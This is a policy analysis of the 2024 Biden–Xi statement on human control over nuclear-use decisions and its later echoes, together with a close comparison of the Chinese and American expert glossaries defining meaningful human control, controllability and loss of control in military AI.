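Each government published its own account of the meeting. The White House released *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese text is a Xinhua dispatch by Han Mo and Yang Yijun (2024), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its official English counterpart, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

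| Subject | White House | Xinhua, in Chinese | Chinese foreign ministry, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 ("should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons") | The same as the American wording, with "stressed" for "affirmed" |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included | Included |
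| Risks and safety of AI systems | The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks and improve safety | No such sentence | No such sentence |
| Military AI in general | Weigh the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No such sentence | No such sentence |

The Chinese verb is slightly milder. In Chinese, the presidents "believe" (认为) that human control should continue, while in English they affirm or stress a need for it. The nuclear clause does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" in any version, but it appears in a passage on AI. Taken literally, it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger that used no AI.

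The Chinese clause is also ambiguous. On the narrow reading, people control 核武器使用的决定, "the decision on the use of nuclear weapons". But the clause can also be read as referring to "the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons". On this broad reading, the presidents are upholding an existing policy that people control the use itself, not just the decision. The foreign ministry's English version supports the narrow reading, which is probably what both sides intended, but a lawyer with only the Chinese text could argue that human control has to last until the missiles are launched.

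China is very unlikely to have objected to the words "prudent and responsible", since in 2023 it had called on all countries to take that attitude to military AI. It may have preferred not to record an understanding with the United States about non-nuclear weapons, but this is a guess.

### One nuclear decision in six steps

Armed forces call the equipment and procedures that support such a decision nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Suppose a Chinese satellite signals a missile launch from across the Pacific. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders who wanted to respond before the warheads landed would have only minutes to decide.

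| Step | What AI could do | Does the 2024 sentence apply? |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** satellites and radars pick up a launch | Tell missiles from space rockets, clouds and noise | No |
| **Assessment:** officers judge whether the attack is real and who launched it | Combine reports and estimate how likely an attack is | No |
| **Options:** staff prepare possible responses | Draft plans, match weapons to targets, rank the results | No |
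| **Order:** the leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Recommend an answer | Yes, in both languages |
| **Transmission:** the order reaches the missile crews | Route it around damaged links and check the codes | Not in English; yes on the broad Chinese reading |
| **Launch:** the crews fire | Prepare and fire the missiles | Not in English; yes on the broad Chinese reading |

AI can therefore do much of the work, including work that the leader's decision depends on, without breaching the statement. In September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite detected sunlight reflected off clouds and reported it as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If software had done his job and passed the warning up as confirmed, Soviet leaders would still have made the decision themselves, which would have met the 2024 standard even though they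 were acting on a false warning.

An order that a leader gives in advance is harder to classify as human control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. A government could go further and let software launch weapons if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with headquarters. A person would have made the decision to launch, but perhaps years earlier and with a different crisis in mind. The word "maintain" in the statement suggests control that continues up to the moment of use. That is a decent argument against counting such a system as human control, but neither government has explicitly addressed the question.

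American policy already went further than the Lima statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and assessment, and "executing" covers transmission and launch. The commitment Xi accepted in Lima covers roughly the decision itself, without those earlier and later steps. Britain and France joined the United States in a pledge similar to the Pentagon's in 2022.

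### A political statement

Neither account of the Lima meeting contains definitions, a procedure for checking compliance or a penalty for breaking the promise, and it would be very hard to find a legal duty in either. Informal documents can occasionally bind states. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, but the foreign ministers had signed those minutes and recorded specific commitments in them. In Lima each side wrote its own summary, and the presidents affirmed a "need".

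In late 2025 the General Assembly demanded that people keep "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that integrate AI. This is much wider than the 2024 statement because it covers the whole apparatus, not only the leader's order. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

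The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, voted against the General Assembly resolution. China did not vote against it, but it is unconfirmed whether China voted in favour, abstained or stayed away. A government could consistently accept the Lima sentence and reject the resolution, because the resolution goes further. The American vote is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's 2022 promise, although a different president was in office by then. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, even when they use the word "demand".

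India, which also has nuclear weapons, took a position close to the Lima sentence on 19 October 2026. Its delegate, Manish Tewari, told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also said that AI in nuclear command and control raised real questions, but did not propose banning it.

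### The summits of 2026

Xi met Donald Trump three times in 2026. Human control came up repeatedly, but what humans were meant to control changed. In May, the two leaders agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September, shortly before their next meeting, China and the United States were still divided over how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons, according to an AFP report in The Standard (2026).

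At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that “要保持人类对人工智能技术的管控” ("humans must maintain management and control of AI technology"), Xinhua reported. The two sides also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the planned talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and expected them to take place by November. It is unconfirmed whether the talks took place by then.

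In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked both countries to “确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下” ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"). This is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers AI everywhere and at all times, but also vaguer because it does not specify any decision that a person must make. Xinhua attributed the words to Xi alone, and its account of the meeting contains nothing about nuclear weapons.

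The American account went further. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the next day that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had just described the agreement as applying to "any military decisions", so it is unclear whether "major" limits it. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who relays a machine's order is involved in it without controlling it.

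VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that Bessent's claim appears in no written statement from the talks. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits on the technology but had not discussed definitions. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reported the remark in 張涵語 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ("Trump: discussed AI with President Xi, both agree that some limits are a good thing"). The understanding is weak evidence of a Chinese commitment on conventional weapons until China confirms it in its own words.

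Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, adds that they pledged to cooperate on AI. It is unconfirmed whether they repeated the Lima sentence, which connects the two subjects. If they did, Russia would have joined it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

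### How Chinese experts read it

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, treats the Lima statement as a foundation for further agreements. His essay is in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (June 2026). He calls the consensus "a clear red line" for the military use of AI, particularly in nuclear matters. But he describes it as a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", which is broader than the wording of either government's English version. Control of the weapons would include storing, moving and firing them, while the presidents mentioned only the decision to use them.

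Sun wants to extend the principle to more countries and more systems. China and the United States could ask Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear powers to adopt it, and could promote it together at the United Nations. Britain and France should be easy to persuade, given their 2022 pledge. China and the United States could also apply the principle to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential", a term Sun leaves to unofficial talks between experts to define. Anti-satellite weapons might count, because destroying an enemy's warning satellites could make its leaders think a nuclear attack was coming.

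An extension of this kind would address a gap in the Lima sentence. One PLA Daily contributor imagined AI systems locking onto missile silos as soon as a war began. If a conventional missile then hit a silo, nobody would have decided to use a nuclear weapon, so the Lima sentence would not apply. But the country that owned the silo might still respond with a nuclear weapon.

Sun considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and thinks both countries should consider its possible benefits. He proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps, identifying the risks at each step and then agreeing on red lines. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with his claim that a clear line already exists. That line is clear only for the order to use nuclear weapons, and governments would still have to draw one for the other steps.

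Sun prefers to deepen agreement on principles before attempting detailed military talks, because nuclear forces are too secret for much openness in the near term, verification is difficult, and the two governments do not trust each other. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see whether software wrote the list of options given to a leader.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argues that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may struggle to tell a technical malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. The Lima statement does not address this problem, which is a failure of assessment in the six-step sequence. Her remedies include better communication about major AI incidents, so that one government can at least ask the other what has happened.

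Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is more sceptical about broad promises of human involvement. He told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He was commenting on the understanding that Bessent described, but his objection also applies to the Lima statement. The Lima statement does specify a decision, which is its main advantage over the later promises, but a leader with six minutes to make that decision could still rely on a machine's recommendation.

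### Why China accepted a plain sentence

Few of China's reasons for agreeing to the statement are documented, and the rest are inferred. China's account of the Lima meeting reports Xi's view that AI is a global challenge that calls for cooperation between China and the United States. This explains why he would discuss the subject but not why he accepted the statement's wording. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that the agreement followed months of resistance, but it is unconfirmed who resisted.

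China probably gave up very little by agreeing to the sentence. If the Party's leaders are reluctant to delegate military decisions, as Kania thought, that reluctance is presumably strongest for nuclear weapons. PLA writing is consistent with this. Yuan Yi and his co-authors would have given AI command of air defence but not of weapons of mass destruction. Their article shows that the two positions can coexist in PLA thinking, but it does not show that the article influenced Xi.

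Speed may also matter. Defending a ship against a missile attack requires many decisions in seconds, while the decision to use nuclear weapons is rare and belongs to very few people. China also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders could in principle wait until an attack had landed and still have time to decide, as long as enough missiles and communications survived. This reason would be much weaker if China came to rely on launching its missiles on warning of an attack.

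The statement also did not limit China's arsenal. The Korea Times notes that China rejects three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because it has far fewer of them than the United States and Russia. In Lima, China could make a responsible promise about nuclear weapons without accepting inspections or a limit on their number. If China was the one that resisted for months, it may have feared that even this promise would draw it into arms-control talks, so the absence of such concessions would not fully explain why it agreed.

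Human control is harder for China to define for conventional weapons, because the "relevant weapon systems" in its official formula could include thousands of machines, some of which Chinese companies hope to sell. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so it falls under both. A person must control the decision to use it with a nuclear warhead, but when it carries a conventional one, China has left itself room to argue about whether the missile is "relevant" and how much of the attack a person must control.

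## The parallel Chinese and American glossaries

Before Xi and Biden met in Lima, a group of Chinese and American experts had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They met in an unofficial dialogue that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had organised since 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists that understanding among the results, along with a plan to define AI terms so that each side would know precisely what the other meant. The experts intended to write one glossary but produced two.

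### How one glossary became two

Xiao Qian of CISS described the dialogue's origins in Brookings' January 2025 webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. Brookings proposed the talks after a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and the two teams first met that October. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the talks. The teams met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years.

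Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought some of the most useful early work was a set of memos in which each team described how AI systems fail. The memos gave each government less reason to cut corners out of a belief that its rival was ignoring the dangers. The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident.

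Xiao said that the five recognised nuclear powers had encouraged the experts by publishing a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult talks. In September 2023 the terminology working group still intended to release a joint US-China glossary, according to CISS (2023). The Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) says 25 of these reached "joint interpretation". That probably overstates the agreement, because participants at the September 2023 meeting called them "overlapping entries" and agreed to keep discussing how to interpret them.

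The method had changed by February 2024, when the teams met in Munich and compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published for six terms, including autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. Brookings explains that they did not want "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition". Their reason for giving up the joint text is unconfirmed. One likely difficulty is that the Chinese government had published much less than the American government. Schneider said in 2025 that the United States had issued policies on military AI, but the Americans were "still waiting" for public Chinese equivalents.

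The two 2024 editions keep only the layout of the joint plan. They have nearly the same 26 headings, in the same five groups, but each team wrote its entries separately. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the working group in September 2023, defended this approach. She said that in discussing "meaningful human control", the experts were mapping how different security cultures and perceptions of risk shape each side's understanding. A joint entry might have hidden those differences behind a vague phrase acceptable to both sides.

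Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, told the webinar that the leaders' nuclear agreement "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is doubtful, because there was no common glossary and neither 2024 edition has an entry on nuclear decisions. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who led the American team, said only that the presidents had endorsed a principle the experts already agreed on.

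### The authors and their standing

CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) is the English version of the Chinese group's glossary, and it names 14 members. Half of them worked at CISS, including Xiao and Sun Chenghao. The others came from several institutions:

- Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin are professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Zhu directs its institute for defence strategy and co-wrote the 2019 review of *Army of None*.
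- Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling are retired senior colonels who used to work at the PLA's National Defense University.
- Li Qiang directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, a civilian university.
- Lu Chuanying and Qi Haotian are international relations scholars at Tongji University and Peking University.

The group was therefore not entirely outside the armed forces. Neither Zhu Qichao nor Xie is on the longer list of project members that CISS had published in April 2024, but that list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". They may have been among these unnamed members, but this is a guess. Zhu Rongsheng, who wrote about the coalitions behind "human control", is on the April list but not among the 14.

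Neither government has adopted its experts' glossary. Brookings (2024) credits its glossary to the American experts in the dialogue without naming them. It states that none of the definitions is official or authoritative and that official policy will supersede them. The Chinese group calls its work "阶段性成果" ("interim results") and issued it through a university centre rather than a ministry. R. David Edelman, an American participant, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability".

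Both groups quote official documents, and the quotations keep whatever authority the originals have. The Americans rely heavily on Pentagon directives and manuals. The Chinese draw on the PLA's 2011 dictionary, national technical standards, military encyclopaedias and government position papers. Where they found no official definition, they wrote their own or compiled one from Chinese scholarship, and these entries show only what a well-connected group of experts was willing to publish.

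Both glossaries first appeared on 30 August 2024. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides exchanged 20 terms about AI risk in February 2025 and that each then defined nine of them. Brookings added its nine on 15 March, a week before CISS published that report. On 20 January 2026, Brookings added one more term and CISS posted a second part devoted to "loss of control". That was presumably Brookings's new term too, though Brookings doesn't date its entries individually. According to CISS (2026), the teams discussed the vocabulary of "loss of control" again at their fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026.

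### Two definitions of meaningful human control

The Chinese group renders "meaningful human control" as 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control", instead of the usual 有意义的人类控制, so a search for the usual phrase will miss the entry. The group says that the term is "不是一个官方军事术语" ("not an official military term") and that scholars proposed it in papers. The first statement is fair, but the second leaves out the campaigners who promoted the phrase and the diplomats who had argued about it for a decade.

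The group's own understanding is that “由人类进行最后确认” ("humans make the final confirmation") at critical points in a mission, such as target verification, target lock and the moment before a strike. Humans should not rely entirely on the predictions or judgments of sensors or of the weapon itself. In the English version, the weapon systems are "confirmed by humans", which omits "final" and suggests that people approve the weapon rather than the attack. Neither version requires the person to understand the weapon, know what is around the target or have time to think.

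The American entry approaches the subject from the other side. Its authors took it from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, and it has three parts:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons;
- they have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context;
- the weapon has been through design and testing, and its operators through training, that ensure effective control over its use.

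This entry does not specify when a person must act. An informed decision to launch could satisfy it, even if the weapon later picks the target. Meaningful human control is not American policy, since the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The American glossary quotes that phrase but lists it under "trustworthy AI" and does not explain how it relates to meaningful human control.

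Neither 2024 glossary has an entry for "human in the loop", although the experts used the phrase. Lu said that almost everyone in the crisis exercises had stressed keeping a human in the loop. The Chinese entry on meaningful human control comes close to defining the phrase, because it requires a final confirmation, which means the weapon has to wait for a person. The American glossary has no such requirement under "meaningful human control".

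Both glossaries have an entry for "human-machine interaction", but neither entry deals much with control. The Chinese group describes the civilian computing field, in which people and computers exchange input and output, and its examples include speech recognition and virtual reality. The American entry covers any activity by which operators engage with unmanned systems to achieve a mission's goals. Neither would help a diplomat decide how much interaction is "necessary" under China's 2022 paper.

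### Controllability and its loss

The Chinese group notes that 可控性 ("controllability") is “又称为‘人类控制’” ("also known as 'human control'"). Under its definition, human judgment should be part of developing, deploying and using an AI system, so that people can effectively direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate its actions. The group also includes legal and ethical standards and an accountability mechanism that makes humans ultimately responsible. In a footnote, it cites the Chinese government's 2021 position paper on military AI, among other sources.

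This entry treats "human judgment", the American phrase, as part of human control. China's delegation took the same view at the September 2026 talks. Chinese experts had combined the two ideas in print two years earlier, though that doesn't show that the delegates used the glossary.

The Americans added "AI controllability" only in 2025. They define it as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making process and output. Their definition begins with understanding, which the Chinese group covers in separate entries on explainability and predictability. The American glossary has a separate term, "AI governability", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. So an American who promises a "controllable" weapon might mean that its designers understand it, while a Chinese listener could take this as a promise that somebody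 can stop it.

Li Qiang alone wrote the Chinese entry on 失控 ("loss of control") in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He reports that Chinese literature had no definition of the term for AI. He proposes that control is lost when either the system does not run according to the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively supervise and intervene in its operation. The American definition covers only the second case, in which humans are unable to direct or oversee a system. A drone that attacks the wrong truck while its operator can still stop it therefore meets Li's definition but not the American one.

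Read literally, Li's second alternative also covers a fire-and-forget missile that works perfectly, since nobody can intervene after launch. He probably didn't mean to include such missiles. His sources are mostly about civilian AI risks, including systems that become self-aware and compete with humanity for control.

Li also suggests that two legal tests of a state's responsibility for an armed group could apply by analogy, with "the AI system" in place of the group. A state has "overall control" if it pays for or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts.

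The analogy is risky. An armed group consists of people who make their own choices, so lawyers need a test to connect it to a state. A missile belongs to the army that fires it, and the state already answers for what its army does. If a prosecutor or court adopted the stricter test, a state could argue that it did not control an attack because it had never ordered one on the particular truck its weapon selected. That would create a gap in responsibility that does not exist under the current rules.

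### Autonomous weapons and the restated 2022 paper

The American group takes its definition of "autonomous weapons" from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The Chinese group gives no definition under that heading and instead reproduces passages from the Chinese government's 2022 working paper about the purpose of autonomy, the stages of the "killing chain" and the case for separating acceptable from unacceptable weapons. These passages explain why China opposes a general ban.

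The group says more about "intelligent weapons" (智能武器), the kind of term that Kania found Chinese strategists prefer. It defines them as weapons with some capacity to decide, recognise, track and attack by themselves. It says that people should have the "必要的干预能力" ("necessary ability to intervene") in the more autonomous ones, but does not specify how much ability is necessary. The group compiled this from 20 years of Chinese scholarship.

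The glossary also restates the government's five characteristics and its conditions for an acceptable weapon. Several words differ from the English paper that China submitted in 2022:

| Subject | Government's English, 2022 | Group's Chinese, 2024 | Group's English, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second characteristic | Autonomy | 全自主性, "full autonomy" | Full autonomy |
| Third characteristic | Impossibility of termination | 无法终止性, "inability to terminate" | Irreversibility |
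| Fifth characteristic | Learning that exceeds human expectations | 超出人的预测, "exceeds human prediction" | Exceeding human prediction |
| How people can use an acceptable weapon | In a "manageable" manner, among other things | 可控, "controllable" | Controllably |
| Stopping an acceptable weapon | People can suspend it at any time | 可随时中止其运行, "can suspend its operation at any time" | Allows human intervention at any time |

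The group's Chinese text also has 全 ("full"), so the group's translator did not introduce the "full" in "full autonomy." Either the group added the word or the government's English version left it out. The group's footnotes cite a July 2022 file on the UN's website with "Chinese" in its name, which suggests that the government issued a Chinese text. It is unconfirmed whether that text has 全自主性 or only 自主性 ("autonomy"), so the glossary is not proof of the original wording.

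The test is the same under either label, but "full autonomy" describes it more accurately than "autonomy". A diplomat who reads only "autonomy" on the list might wrongly think that China objects to any weapon that picks its own targets.

The glossary is better evidence for the Chinese word behind "manageable". Its Chinese text uses 可控 both in the passage on separating the two classes and in the conditions for acceptable weapons. The group's English version has "manageable" in the first place, as the government's paper does, and "controllably" in the second. The government's word was therefore probably 可控 too.

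Changing "suspend" to "intervention" alters the requirement. An operator who can give a drone a new search area can intervene, but may have no command that stops an attack. In this case, the Chinese supports the government's stricter English. The Chinese words for "suspend" (中止) and "terminate" (终止) are both pronounced zhōngzhǐ, so an interpreter who only hears the word can't be sure whether a speaker means that a weapon can pause or that somebody can end its mission.

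"Irreversibility" is a poor translation of China's third characteristic, which concerns whether anyone can end the operation. Every fatal shot is irreversible, including one from a rifle.

### Who decides in the "chain of decision"

Both glossaries list the same six steps under the heading "chain of decision" (决策链). The Chinese group defines all six and is surprisingly willing to delegate the early ones to a machine.

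| Step | What happens | Who does it in the Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target identification (目标识别) | Classifies the object and decides whether it is friendly or hostile | The AI system |
| Target confirmation (目标确认) | Checks the identification and confirms that the target is lawful | The AI system |
| Action authorisation (行动授权) | Gives the AI system authority to act within set limits, under human supervision | Unstated, presumably a person |
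| Decision confirmation (决策确认) | Reviews the AI system's decision for legality, feasibility and risk | Unstated: "a series of processes and mechanisms" |
| Task termination (任务终止) | Ends the task, for example because the system has completed it or run out of resources | Unstated |
| Task reset (任务重置) | Restarts the task or changes its conditions | Unstated |

The second step is hard to reconcile with the group's entry on meaningful human control, in which a person gives the final confirmation during target verification. The two are consistent if the machine verifies the target first and a person then checks its work. The fourth step could be that human check, but software could also carry out its "processes and mechanisms".

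It is also awkward that a group that included a military lawyer would have software confirm that a target is lawful. If only people have legal duties, as the ICRC argues, the software's output is at most advice to the person still responsible for the judgment.

Under the same heading, the Americans define four different terms: target development, target acquisition, positive identification and target validation. Most of this comes from a 2013 manual on joint targeting, which describes the work of military staffs. Validation is the most useful of the four here. It means checking, during an operation, whether a planned target still serves the objective, whether its location is accurate and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. But the Americans don't define authorisation or termination, although both words are in their heading.

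### A strike two hours after approval

Suppose that at noon an operator approves one model of enemy rocket launcher as a target and a ten-by-ten-kilometre square of countryside as the search area. At two o'clock, a loitering munition searching the square finds a launcher of that model, selects it and strikes. The munition has passed its tests, and the operator is properly trained.

The attack does not meet the Chinese group's definition of meaningful human control. At noon nobody could verify or lock onto the launcher because the munition had not yet found it, and at two o'clock nobody confirmed anything. The munition identified the object as the right kind of launcher using only its own sensors. The approval did come before the strike, and the group lists its critical points only as examples, but accepting that approval as enough would make the word "final" pointless, since the decision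 that mattered came two hours later.

Under the American entry, the answer depends on what the operator knew. In an empty desert where only the enemy has such launchers, the noon decision could be informed, conscious and lawful, so the attack would meet the entry's standard. If the square includes the edge of a town, information from noon may be worthless by two o'clock, because a launcher can move beside a clinic. The entry contains no time limit, so somebody has to judge how quickly the information goes out of date.

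The government says people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Whether the munition meets this condition depends on its data link. Without one, it stops meeting the condition as soon as it is out of reach. If the link works throughout the flight, the munition meets the condition even if the operator sleeps for the whole two hours, though it would still have to meet the government's other conditions, including compliance with humanitarian law.

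| How the attack goes | Chinese group: final human confirmation | American entry: informed and lawful decision | Government: suspension at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert, no data link | Fails | Probably passes | Fails |
| Empty desert, working link, nobody confirms the target | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| Edge of a town, working link, nobody confirms the target | Fails | Probably fails | Passes |
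| Edge of a town, the operator glances at a blurred picture and confirms | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Edge of a town, the operator studies the surroundings and confirms | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The hurried operator in the fourth row shows the weakness of the Chinese group's definition, which requires a confirmation but does not require it to be based on any knowledge. The first row shows that the American definition allows a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as the decision to launch it was good.

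The government and the Chinese experts also differ over what happens if the operator does nothing. Under the government's test, the munition may strike unless somebody stops it, while under the experts' definition it must wait until somebody confirms the strike. The glossary is therefore not proof that China requires human approval of each strike, because the government has not adopted that rule.

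The experts don't apply that rule throughout their glossary. Their entry on controllability, which they equate with "human control", requires that people be able to supervise, suspend or terminate a system, but it does not require a final confirmation. In the second row, an attentive operator with a working link could meet this requirement without ever confirming the launcher. The munition would then be under 人类控制 ("human control") but not 有目的的人类控制 ("purposeful human control"), as the group uses those terms.
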